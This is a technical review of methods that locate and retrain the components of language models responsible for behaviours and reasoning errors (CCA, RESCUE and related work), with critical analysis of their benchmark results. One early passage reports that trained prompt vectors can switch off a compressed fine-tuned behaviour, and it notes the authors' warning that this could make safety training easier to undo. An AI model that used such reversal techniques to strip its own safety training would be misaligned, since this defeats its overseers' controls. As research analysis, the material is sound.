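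One behaviour was answering "I don't know" to everything. The method closed 73% to 78% of the gates in three of the four models tested, and these models still gave the fixed answer at least 97.5% of the time. It closed only 38% in Vicuna-7B. Writing like Shakespeare was harder to compress. The method closed 30% to 55% of the gates, and the models kept only about a third to two thirds of their style score. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that a style is spread more widely through a model than a fixed reply is.

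They call the remaining part a carrier and describe it as necessary for the behaviour by construction. It is necessary in the sense that closing all its gates restores the original model, but the same would be true of any other set of changes that produced the behaviour. This also does not show that the carrier is enough on its own, since the original weights outside it still work as they did before.

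Lin and colleagues switch a behaviour off without changing the weights. They train a sequence of 20 vectors, placed before the prompt, to make the carrier's activations and the model's output resemble those of the original model. With these vectors in place, the fixed answer appeared at most 1% of the time. The same procedure also changed the output of ordinary fine-tuned models, but in all six comparisons it stayed further from the original model's. This is good evidence that compression made the behaviour easier to reverse. Lin and colleagues warn that this could also make safety training easier to undo.

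Knowing the carrier's location helped less. Vectors trained only to match the original model's output, ignoring the carrier's activations, worked about as well, and slightly better in three of the six comparisons. A simpler explanation may therefore be enough: a model with fewer changes has less to reverse.

The experiment shows that a behaviour can fit into a much smaller change than ordinary fine-tuning makes. But the behaviour may not have been in that small part to begin with, because the method kept training the weights while it closed the gates. Lin and colleagues have not yet tried it on multi-step reasoning.

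### Removing a feature instead of training

Sometimes a model can be repaired without learning anything new, because it already has the right information but also uses information it should ignore. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two professions apart, using biographies in which profession and gender always went together, so the classifier could get the right answer by relying on gender. They found its circuit of learned features, had a person pick out the features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. The classifier then worked better on biographies in which gender no longer predicted profession.

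To do this, the person needed only features clear enough to judge, not a set of counterexamples. This helps when every available example has the same bias. But someone has to recognise that a feature is irrelevant, which is much easier for gender in a job classifier than for a neuron that helps with subtraction.

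## Repair by strengthening the components that favour the right answer

RASTEER multiplies the outputs of reliable components every time the model runs, but does not change their weights. Researchers can make such a change permanent by training only the components that already favour the right answer. They don't need to find out what favours the wrong answer, but the model must already have some way of getting the answer right.

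### Training the heads that read a sum

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, tried an early version of this repair on LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads. They ran path patching on prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to", replacing "plus" with "nothing" in the altered version. Fewer than 5% of the heads lowered the right answer's logit by more than 5% when patched. Most of these heads were in layers 12 to 17 and attended mainly to the numbers or the operator.

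They then trained only the top 32 heads on four collections of maths problems. These heads contain 67 million weights, about 1% of the model. The table shows accuracy on the four maths tests and on two general ones, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and CSQA (general question answering).

| Weights trained | GSM8K | AddSub | SingleEq | SVAMP | MMLU | CSQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
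| None | 14.6% | 30.5% | 65.4% | 34.7% | 46.0% | 59.8% |
| All | 24.6% | 53.7% | 68.2% | 50.3% | 40.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 heads | 27.4% | 50.6% | 69.7% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 59.6% |

Training the heads beat full fine-tuning on three of the four maths tests and barely changed the general scores. But full fine-tuning used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) and might have done less damage with a lower one. The number of heads trained made little difference. On GSM8K, training 8 heads gave 25.4% and training 64 gave 27.3%.

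Zhang and colleagues compared their heads with random ones in a knockout test, and knocking out the random heads had little effect. Their main training experiments don't include such a comparison. Nur'aini and colleagues later found that most of the benefit of their method came from training very few heads, regardless of which ones, and the same could be true of Zhang and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues also identified their 32 heads using one-step sums that the model got right, so these heads may have little to do with where a longer solution goes wrong.

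### The word that decides the answer

Prakash and colleagues, this time at Apple, start from complete solutions instead. They published their method, Constructive Circuit Amplification (CCA), in December 2025 and tested it on two sizes each of the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They read the models' wrong solutions and found that most errors were in the reasoning, not the arithmetic.

For each training problem, the researchers need one right and one wrong solution. The model first writes a solution by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The researchers then look for a solution of the other kind by sampling, which picks tokens with some randomness. They drop the problem if sampling doesn't produce one.

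The next step is to find the pivotal token, the one that determines which answer the model reaches. One example is a problem about 67 fourth graders, 38 of them girls. Two solutions by Gemma-2-9B begin almost identically, but after "38 are girls" one has a comma and the other a full stop. The prefix method, the simpler of the two methods, treats this first difference as pivotal, so it would train the model to favour one punctuation mark over the other. Yet when the model continues greedily after the full stop, it still reaches the right answer.

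The branching method tests each token instead. It gives the model longer and longer beginnings of the sampled solution, $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and lets the model finish each one greedily. Let $f(y_1,\dots,y_k)$ be the final answer the model reaches from the first $k$ tokens. If the sampled solution is the wrong one, $y_k$ is pivotal when

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}) \text{ is right and } f(y_1,\dots,y_k) \text{ is wrong}.$$

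If the sampled solution is the right one, "right" and "wrong" are swapped. In the example, the model writes that 6 girls were absent, then "but", and the decision comes at the next word. The model goes on to the right answer if that word is "the" and to a wrong one if it is "no", presumably because it then claims that no boys were absent.

Each pair of solutions gives one training example, which consists of the text up to the decision, a desired token ("the") and an undesired one ("no"). Branching is much slower than the prefix method because finding a pivotal token at position 60 takes about 60 completed solutions.

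The pivotal token can never be the model's most probable token at that point, because greedy decoding would have produced it anyway and the answer could not have changed. So on a problem that the model normally solves, "the" is already more probable than "no", and training can only widen the gap. Training has to reverse the order only on problems that the model normally gets wrong. The data contain both kinds of problem, so only some of the data serve to repair errors.

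### A mask that doubles outputs

To find the components that favour the desired tokens, Prakash and colleagues use desiderata-based component masking (DCM). Each component has a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which changes its output $h_i$ to

$$m_i \cdot 2h_i + (1-m_i)\,h_i = (1+m_i)\,h_i .$$

A mask value of 0 leaves a component's output unchanged, and a value of 1 doubles it. This mask removes none of the output, unlike the masks used to discover circuits, which replace that output with a corrupted one.

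Each MLP neuron has one mask value, and the queries, keys and values of the attention heads have separate ones. Doubling a head's values doubles what it writes to the residual stream, while doubling its queries makes its attention more selective. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get 73% and 27% of the attention. Doubling the queries doubles these scores to 4 and 2, and the tokens then get 88% and 12%.

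The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the mask to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\ell_{\text{desired}} - \ell_{\text{undesired}}\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i ,$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit and $\lambda$ is the price of amplifying a component. Writing $D$ for the difference between the two logits, the slope of the loss at $m_i = 0$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i} = -\,h_i^{\top}\nabla_{h_i} D + \lambda .$$

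The mask value therefore rises from zero only if $h_i^{\top}\nabla_{h_i} D$, an estimate of how much doubling the component would increase $D$, is greater than $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, the mask value rises for a neuron with an estimated effect of 0.003 but not for one with 0.0005. Edge attribution patching uses the same kind of score, but with the change in activation instead of the whole activation.

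A component that outputs zero on a prompt cannot score, because doubling zero gives zero. The search therefore misses neurons that should have fired but didn't, which Nikankin and colleagues found to be common in arithmetic. Prakash and colleagues call the selected set a circuit, but they never ablate it or the rest of the model. Their search identifies components that help when amplified, but it doesn't test whether those components are sufficient or necessary for the right answer.

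### Fifty steps of training

In the last stage, Prakash and colleagues train only the weights of the components that the mask selected and freeze all the others. Training runs for 50 steps, each on the whole dataset. The loss is again the negative logit difference, but without the penalty.

This loss has no minimum. Increasing a lead of 5 to 10 lowers it as much as turning a deficit of 5 into a tie, although a lead of 5 already makes the desired token about 150 times as likely as the other. Training could therefore keep widening leads without changing any answer. To guard against this, the researchers regularly measure accuracy on 400 separate problems and keep the most accurate version of the model. They also try seven learning rates.

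As a control, they repeat this stage with the same data and loss but without the mask, so that training can change any component.

### Results on new versions of the same problems

The problems come from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns 100 school maths problems from GSM8K into templates. Each template has 50 versions with different details, such as the numbers. Prakash and colleagues used 26 versions of each template for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing. They trained only on templates where the model's accuracy was below 80%, but tested on all 100. The table gives the accuracy on the 2,000 test problems. For CCA, it gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

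| Model | Original | Prefix, masked | Prefix, unmasked | Branching, masked | Branching, unmasked | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 84.8 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 1.1 | 88.1 ± 1.5 | 87.5 ± 1.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 44.0 ± 1.1 | 50.2 ± 1.8 | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 53.2 ± 0.9 | 57.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 76.2 ± 0.2 | 78.6 ± 0.5 | 78.4 ± 0.6 | 79.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 77.2 ± 1.8 | 77.7 ± 0.6 | 79.4 ± 0.6 | 80.6 ± 1.2 | 74.6 |

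With branching, masked CCA improved every model by 4.4 to 11.4 percentage points. These gains required little data; for Gemma-2-9B, 512 training examples were enough for a gain of 7.4 points.

But the test problems are new versions of the same templates, so the gains don't show that the models got better at unfamiliar kinds of problem. Gemma-2-9B trained on only 26 of the 100 templates. If its whole gain came from those 26, its accuracy on them rose by about 28 points. Separate scores for the 26 and the other 74 would show whether the training also helped with templates it did not cover.

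Choosing the right token matters. Branching beat the prefix method in all eight comparisons, by 1.8 to 8.5 points. The two datasets for each model were almost the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference.

The mask made much less difference. With branching, masked training scored higher than unmasked training on two models and lower on the other two, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Differences of that size are about what one would expect from the choice of test problems and the variation between runs. CCA's largest gain, 12.1 points, came from training Gemma-2-2B without a mask.

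The one large gap also favours training without the mask. With the prefix method, Gemma-2-2B reached 50.2% without the mask and 44.0% with it. One possible reason is that many of the supposedly pivotal tokens were as unimportant as the comma in the example. The mask would then have selected components that deal with punctuation or wording, while unmasked training could still use other components.

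The results support the claim that training only the selected components is enough. They don't show that these components are better to train than others, because no experiment trained an equal number of other components. A later section discusses what the unmasked result implies about the cause of the errors.

### How restrictive the mask is

In the abstract listed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Prakash and colleagues repeat the main figures from December, a gain of up to 11.4 points from changing "as little as 1.59%" of components. But 1.59% is the largest share changed in any model. The smallest is 0.13%, for Gemma-2-9B with the prefix method.

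These small figures overstate how restrictive the mask is, because almost all of the components counted are MLP neurons and the mask is less restrictive for attention. The table gives the average number of components selected with branching.

| Model | Share of all components | Heads with selected queries | Selected MLP neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 337 of 672 | 649 of 602,112 |
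| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 180 of 208 | 3,969 of 239,616 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 767 of 1,600 | 1,567 of 552,960 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 376 of 1,024 | 494 of 352,256 |

The mask left the query weights trainable in half of the attention heads in Gemma-2-9B and nearly nine in ten in Gemma-2-2B. A head's query matrix in Gemma-2-9B has about 920,000 weights, compared with about 11,000 for an MLP neuron. Together, the selected queries, keys, values and neurons made up roughly 3% to 8% of each model's weights. That is more than LoRA normally trains at rank 16, the rank used in this study.

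This may partly explain why removing the mask changed so little. Masked training could already adjust what a large share of the heads attend to, and a decision such as "the" or "no" may depend mostly on whether the model attends to the right part of the question. A much stricter mask would better test whether a small set of components is enough.

The selection also varied between runs. For Gemma-2-9B, the number of selected neurons averaged 649 with a standard deviation of 449, but accuracy varied by only 1.5 points, so quite different selections apparently worked about equally well.

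### The comparison with LoRA

CCA did better than LoRA on Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B, and worse on the other two models. This comparison is weak evidence about whether training selected components is better, because the two methods also learned from different data. CCA used between 512 and 1,244 single decisions in the branching experiments, while LoRA used between 676 and 2,028 of the training problems themselves.

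Prakash and colleagues chose this deliberately. They regard the pairs of desired and undesired tokens as central to CCA, so giving them to LoRA would have blurred the difference between the methods. They also thought the dataset was too small to train LoRA adequately. These are reasonable grounds for comparing two complete methods, but the comparison does not show which part of CCA is responsible for its advantage. The data and the loss are a more likely explanation than the mask, because unmasked CCA also performed well with the same data. Training LoRA on the same pairs would have tested this directly.

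LoRA's results are also less certain, because each comes from a single run, at whichever of eight learning rates gave the highest test accuracy. For Gemma-2-9B, the best rate gave 85.0%, but the next lower rate gave 79.3% and the next higher 66.8%, so the best result could be partly luck. On OLMo-2-7B, the five highest rates all lowered accuracy by at least seven points. LoRA training on these problems was evidently sensitive to the learning rate, so outperforming it on two models is a modest achievement.

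### Effects on other abilities

Prakash and colleagues tested the repaired models on MMLU, on factual questions from TriviaQA, and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The table shows the change in percentage points after masked training with branching.

| Model | MMLU, humanities | MMLU, science and maths | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
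| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Unmasked training with branching was just as harmless, lowering no score by more than 0.6 points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training all the weights of LLaMA2-7B lowered scores on both general tests by over five points, possibly because they trained for two full passes through their data at a fixed learning rate, while CCA takes 50 steps and keeps the version with the best validation score. Stopping early may protect other abilities about as well as freezing most of the model does.

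The mask did help in one case. Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA after unmasked training with the prefix method, but only 0.4 after masked training. Maths accuracy was the same either way. A mask may therefore be a useful precaution when the training signal is poor, even if it doesn't improve the repair itself.

These general tests can miss serious damage. In the LoRA run with the highest learning rate, OLMo-2-7B fell from 73.9% to 44.2% on GSM-Symbolic, yet its scores on TriviaQA and both parts of MMLU rose slightly, and it lost only 2.1 points on TruthfulQA. Some of the fall may be due to format, since the scoring requires an exact match with the right answer. But none of the general tests requires a worked solution, so a model could get much worse at writing one without losing points on them. Other tasks with several steps, such as programming or logic puzzles, would be a stricter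 check on a repaired model.

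## Repair by locating and retraining an error circuit

Constructive Circuit Amplification looks for components that help a model reach the right answer. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published RESCUE (Reasoning-Error Sparse-Circuit Uncovering and Editing), which instead looks for components whose removal turns wrong answers into right ones, then retrains them. They tested it on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models with about eight billion weights each.

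### A set of components to switch off

Researchers test an ordinary circuit by keeping it and ablating the rest of the model. Liu and colleagues instead test an error circuit $\mathcal{C}$ by ablating it and comparing the remaining model's answers with the correct ones. Accuracy should rise on problems that the full model $\mathcal{G}$ gets wrong and stay the same on problems it gets right.

The ablated model $\mathcal{G}\setminus\mathcal{C}$ keeps all its attention heads and at least 98.5% of its MLP rows, so most components still receive fairly normal inputs. Abnormal inputs are therefore a less serious weakness here than in other circuit tests. But removing an error circuit only has to correct the answers, whereas an ordinary circuit has to match the model. The ablated model may reach the correct answers in a way that the intact model never uses.

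RESCUE removes a row by setting its output to zero, and the effect depends on which matrix the row belongs to. In both models, neuron $j$ of an MLP block has the activation

$$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{u}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\mathbf{g}_j$ and $\mathbf{u}_j$ are its gate and up rows. SiLU is zero at zero, so removing either row silences the neuron completely. Removing a down row instead stops the whole block from writing to one coordinate of the residual stream, whichever neurons are active.

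RESCUE does not modify attention heads, so if an error starts in one, the method can only compensate for it in an MLP block. In the bracket-closing experiments of Rai and colleagues, strengthening attention heads corrected nearly all the errors, while strengthening MLP neurons barely helped.

### Answers corrected as little as possible

Liu and colleagues build their data from the GSM8K training problems. They first have the model solve each problem in a fixed format of a few short numbered calculations followed by a final number. They switch off Qwen's extended thinking mode, so the model might avoid some of its errors if it could reason at length. Problems it answers correctly go into a clean set, along with its solutions. For each wrong answer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a corrected solution that keeps every valid step.

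In one problem, Parker buys a string trimmer for \$100 and a leaf blower that costs twice as much. Both are 20% off. She then buys ear muffs for \$50, and the question is how much she spends. The model takes \$20 off each item:

- leaf blower: 200 − 20 = 180
- string trimmer: 100 − 20 = 80
- total: 180 + 80 + 50 = 310

The corrected solution gives 200 − 40 = 160 for the leaf blower and 160 + 80 + 50 = 290 for the total. The model seems to have read 20% as \$20, which happens to be right for the trimmer, so the trimmer step is unchanged.

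The two solutions differ in only four numbers. The model already gives most of the other text a high probability, so most of the training signal comes from the four corrected numbers. A solution written from scratch would also train the model to imitate another author's wording. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training changed far fewer weights when the answers were close to what the model would write itself.

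### Fifteen thousand rows

RESCUE gives every row of the gate, up and down matrices its own mask value. Qwen's published configuration file for Qwen3-8B specifies 36 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 12,288 neurons in each MLP block. The gate and up matrices therefore have 12,288 rows each and the down matrix has 4,096, for a total of 28,672 rows per layer. Llama has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. The table shows what the percentages mean for the circuits found from a mixture of failed maths problems.

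| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP rows | 1,032,192 | 1,048,576 |
| MLP weights | 5.44 billion | 5.64 billion |
| Share of rows in the circuit | 1.49% | 1.40% |
| Rows in the circuit | about 15,400 | about 14,700 |
| Weights in the circuit, if spread evenly | 81 million | 79 million |

The number of weights is approximate because a down row is at least three times as long as a gate or up row. A rank-16 LoRA correction on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama has about 42 million weights. RESCUE changes far fewer rows than LoRA, but it can train more weights.

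### Searching with the corrected answers

The model's weights stay frozen during the search, which only adjusts a score $z_u$ for each row $u$. The score determines how far the row is closed ($c_u$) or open ($m_u$):

$$c_u = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(2\sigma\Big(\frac{z_0 - z_u}{\tau}\Big) - 1\Big), \qquad m_u = 1 - c_u .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is ½ at zero, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the mask responds. Every score starts at $z_0$, so every row starts fully open and the model behaves as usual. If a score falls $\tau$ below $z_0$, $m_u$ drops to 0.54.

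When the model runs, each row is either on or off, and the straight-through estimator passes gradients back to the scores. RESCUE turns off rows whose $m_u$ is below a threshold, starting with the lowest values, up to a fixed share of the rows in each matrix. With a cap of 2%, for example, it could turn off at most 245 of the 12,288 gate rows in one layer of Qwen.

The cap prevents the search from deleting most of one layer, but also from finding a very concentrated circuit. Under a 2% cap, a circuit with 1.4% of all rows would have to draw on matrices that together hold at least 70% of all rows. The even spread that Liu and colleagues found in Qwen may therefore be partly due to the cap. In circuits for single kinds of mistake, the second half of the layers contained 52.6% of the selected rows in Qwen and 65.7% in Llama.

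The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} + \lambda_{\text{clean}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_{\text{keep}}\,\bar{m} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sens}} .$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}$ is low when the masked model gives the corrected solutions a high probability, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is low when it gives a high probability to the solutions that were right from the start. $\bar{m}$ is the average mask value, so its term weakly favours closing rows. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sens}}$ favours closing rows that help with the corrections and keeping open rows that matter for the clean problems. After ten passes through the data, the closed rows form a candidate circuit.

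### Refining the mask on the model's own answers

The supervised search always shows the model the corrected text up to the next token. When it tests whether the model would write "160", the text already contains "200 − 40". A model writing on its own might begin with "each item is \$20 cheaper", and the corrected solution doesn't show which rows to close after that opening.

In the next stage, the masked model therefore writes four solutions of its own to each problem, and RESCUE adjusts the mask by group-relative reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this approach, called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), to DeepSeekMath, a maths model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, whereas older methods train a second network to estimate how good a response should be.

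Each solution gets a reward that combines two scores,

$$r_k = \lambda_{\text{ans}}\, r_{\text{ans},k} + \lambda_{\text{rea}}\, r_{\text{rea},k} .$$

The score $r_{\text{ans}}$ depends on whether the final answer is right. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, grades the reasoning from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, which gives $r_{\text{rea}}$. RESCUE then turns the rewards into advantages,

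$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\max(s, \epsilon)},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose that both scores have a weight of 0.5 and the model writes four solutions to Parker's problem:

| Final answer | Reasoning score | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 290 (right) | 1 | 1.00 | +1.67 |
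| 310 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| 310 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| 350 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The mean reward is 0.375, and so is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the first solution and lowers that of the other three, most of all the last. It does so by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k\,\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\log p(\hat{y}_{k,t} \mid x, \hat{y}_{k,<t}),$$

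averaged over problems. $K$ is the number of solutions, here four, and $T_k$ is the number of tokens in solution $k$. Since the weights are frozen, the only way to change these probabilities is to close or reopen rows.

If all four solutions get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This would happen often on problems chosen because the model fails them. The reasoning score makes it less common because it can give different scores to four wrong solutions. When the rewards are still equal, RESCUE relies more on the corrected solution, which it keeps as an additional training target.

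*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, because it gives extra weight to prompts whose responses hardly differ. If three of four solutions score the same and the fourth scores higher, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, whether it is the only right answer or a wrong one whose reasoning scored a quarter-point higher. Small and perhaps arbitrary judgements by the grading model can therefore change the mask as much as a correct answer does.

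RESCUE adopts GRPO's advantages but not its loss. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training objectives, treats the two as separate design choices. The usual GRPO loss, as described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalises departures from a reference model, while RESCUE's stated loss includes neither the limit nor the penalty.

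If the update for the failed problems would hurt performance on the clean ones, RESCUE removes the conflicting part. It also checks accuracy on both sets and restores the last acceptable mask if an update fails. Once the model solves enough of the failed problems, RESCUE lowers the cap to make the circuit smaller. This stage takes six passes through the data.

### Reopening rows and retraining the rest

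The refined mask may close some rows unnecessarily, so RESCUE tries to reopen them. It starts with the least firmly closed rows and tests them in progressively smaller groups. A group stays open if accuracy on the failed problems and on the clean ones both stay within a small tolerance of the refined mask's. Each comparison is with the refined mask, so small losses cannot add up beyond the tolerance. The rows still closed at the end are the error circuit.

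To repair the model, RESCUE switches all the rows back on and adds a correction $\Delta\mathbf{w}_u$, which starts at zero, to each row in the circuit. It trains only these corrections on the corrected solutions, with extra weight on the tokens of the final answer. Switching the rows off and retraining them are therefore alternative repairs that both start from the original model. Retraining could in principle also switch the rows off, by learning $\Delta\mathbf{w}_u = -\mathbf{w}_u$, but it doesn't have to.

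The retraining loss does not include the clean problems. It also uses fixed solutions, a kind of training that the reinforcement learning stage was meant to improve on. The main protections for the model's earlier abilities are the choice of rows and the small number of them that can change.

### Three different measurements

Liu and colleagues report accuracy on the repair set, first with the circuit switched off and then after retraining, and scores on public benchmarks. The table covers the mixed sets of maths failures, with GSM8K as the public benchmark, and of medical exam failures, with MedMCQA.

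| | Qwen, maths | Llama, maths | Qwen, medical | Llama, medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair set, original model | 0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Repair set, circuit off | 50.5% | 69.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Repair set, retrained | 53.5% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Public test, original model | 80% | 73% | 59% | 59% |
| Public test, circuit off | 84% | 76% | not reported | not reported |
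| Public test, retrained | 91% | 77% | 60% | 59% |

The repair-set scores cover the full set, including the three quarters of the maths problems used for training. Llama's 75.5% could therefore mean that it scored 75.5% on both parts, or 100% on the training problems and only 2% on the rest ($0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.02 = 0.755$). The medical questions have four options each, so if that set was split the same way, a model that had memorised the training questions and guessed on the others would score 81%, which is Llama's score. Llama may not have memorised them, but the score doesn't rule it out.

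The public tests are more informative because none of their questions were in the training data. Before retraining, Llama got 27% of GSM8K wrong. If retraining had corrected these failures at the same rate as those in the repair set, without causing new errors, its score would have risen to about 93%, but it reached only 77%. On MedMCQA, the same calculation gives about 92% for Llama and 91% for Qwen, but their scores hardly changed. Medical questions mostly test separate facts, so learning the answer to one is unlikely to help with another.

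Qwen's maths result is the exception. The calculation predicts 91% on GSM8K, and the retrained model scored 91%. But Qwen also improved from 80% to 86% on GSM8K after RESCUE repaired only its medical errors, and to 85% after LoRA training on the same medical questions. More than half of the 11-point gain may therefore have little to do with faulty arithmetic. Both kinds of training use short worked solutions that end in a clearly marked answer, and Qwen may have got better at producing these.

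The precision of the benchmark scores is also unclear, because Liu and colleagues do not state how many questions they scored. They report whole percentages, and their averages over eight benchmarks are exact averages of these whole numbers. Scoring 100 questions per test would produce this pattern, and so would rounding the scores before averaging them. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, a score near 80% would have a standard error of about one point. On 100 questions, the standard error would be about four points, and Llama's gain on GSM8K would amount to four more correct answers.

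Every experiment except the random-mask one used a single random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the results of a repair vary between runs. For comparison, Prakash and colleagues ran each of their experiments three times, with standard deviations of up to 1.8 points.

### Comparison with LoRA and the supervised search

Liu and colleagues also retrained the candidate circuit from the supervised search, before refinement and pruning, to see what those stages add. They compared both versions with ordinary LoRA on the same maths failures. The table shows results for GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder maths problems), the multi-step arithmetic task from the BBH benchmark, and the average of eight tests of other abilities, including the BBH task.

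| | Original | LoRA | Supervised search only | RESCUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 80% | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen, BBH arithmetic | 98% | 94% | 77% | 97% |
| Qwen, eight other tests | 66.6% | 66.8% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 73% | 50% | 73% | 77% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 48% | 29% | 42% | 47% |
| Llama, BBH arithmetic | 73% | 38% | 62% | 68% |
| Llama, eight other tests | 62.4% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 61.3% |

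RESCUE beat the supervised search by four points on GSM8K in both models. It also did less damage, most clearly to Qwen's arithmetic. This is reasonable evidence that the later stages find better rows to train. The comparison does not isolate how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, because the supervised search also omits pruning.

On Qwen, LoRA finished three points behind RESCUE on GSM8K and did slightly better on the eight other tests. On Llama, it lowered the GSM8K score by 23 points. Such a large drop on the task being trained probably means that the training went wrong, for instance because the learning rate was too high. LoRA was sensitive to its learning rate in Prakash and colleagues' experiments. The 27-point gap between RESCUE and LoRA on Llama therefore mostly reflects a failed LoRA run.

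The average over eight tests understates some of the damage. Seven of them are multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, truthfulness and school maths. Only the BBH task needs a calculation with several steps. Llama lost the most on that task, five points after RESCUE, but this lowers the average by only 0.6 points.

The medical repair had wider side effects on Llama. The model's average over the eight tests fell from 62.4% to 59.8%. It lost four points each on BBH and a set of science questions, and three on TruthfulQA. Its average after LoRA was only slightly lower, at 58.9%. Qwen's average stayed the same after RESCUE, although it also lost four points on BBH.

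Liu and colleagues summarise the side effects by retention, the ratio of new to old scores on these eight tests. It averaged 99.4% over 20 repairs, 14 of which dealt with only one kind of maths problem. For Llama's medical repair, it was 95.8%.

### One circuit for each kind of mistake

A mixed set can contain errors with different causes, so Liu and colleagues also built five sets for each model, each around a single kind of problem. For each set, they took one problem that the model had failed, and Gemini wrote 100 variants with the same solution steps but different names, numbers and settings. They then looked for a separate circuit for each set. The last two columns give the results on reworded versions of the same problems.

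| Model and kind of problem | Original model | Circuit off | Share of rows | Reworded, original model | Reworded, same circuit off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen: misleading premise | 2% | 93% | 0.32% | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen: tracking a changing state | 1% | 91% | 0.31% | 17% | 25% |
| Qwen: average without the lowest value | 4% | 94% | 0.26% | 3% | 16% |
| Qwen: adding up a declining group | 2% | 76% | 0.44% | 1% | 18% |
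| Qwen: working back from a multiplied increase | 0% | 91% | 0.39% | 0% | 23% |
| Llama: gap to a cumulative target | 1% | 95% | 0.62% | 25% | 60% |
| Llama: converting a scale | 36% | 92% | 0.74% | 35% | 53% |
| Llama: percentage risk | 6% | 95% | 0.60% | 26% | 92% |
| Llama: unit price and total cost | 31% | 95% | 0.63% | 42% | 94% |
| Llama: fees and change | 24% | 94% | 0.60% | 15% | 75% |

These results are the strongest evidence for the idea of an error circuit. On the problems about averages, switching off about 2,700 of Qwen's million rows raised accuracy from 4% to 94% without changing the remaining weights. The right answer differs from problem to problem, so the mask cannot have raised accuracy simply by making one number more likely.

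The scores again include the training problems, but those can account for less of the result here. Four fifths of each set were used for training, so even if every training problem came out right, a total of 92% to 95% means at least 60% to 75% on the rest. All five Llama circuits therefore worked on new variants. For Qwen's declining groups, a total of 76% could come entirely from training problems, so it doesn't show any success on new ones.

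Choosing the rows is itself a form of training. A choice of 2,700 rows out of a million can hold about 27,000 bits of information, far more than the 80 numerical answers in a training set. A mask that works on new variants captures something general about them, but part of that may have come from the search rather than the model.

Retraining these circuits left the models' other abilities nearly unchanged. The average over the eight tests moved by at most 0.75 points for Qwen and 1.25 for Llama. GSM8K scores also moved little, as expected when each repair covers only one kind of problem. The exception was Qwen's circuit for declining groups, where retraining raised GSM8K from 80% to 86%. That circuit did worst on its own problems, which is another sign that Qwen's gains on GSM8K do not closely follow how well the repair worked.

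### Random masks

Switching off any few thousand rows might correct some wrong answers by chance. To test this, Liu and colleagues made ten random masks for each of two kinds of problem per model. Each mask switched off as many rows in every matrix as the real circuit did, and went through the same supervised search and reinforcement learning. With the random masks, mean accuracy was between 0.0% and 13.5%, and the best single mask reached 30%. The real circuits reached 90% to 95% on the same problems.

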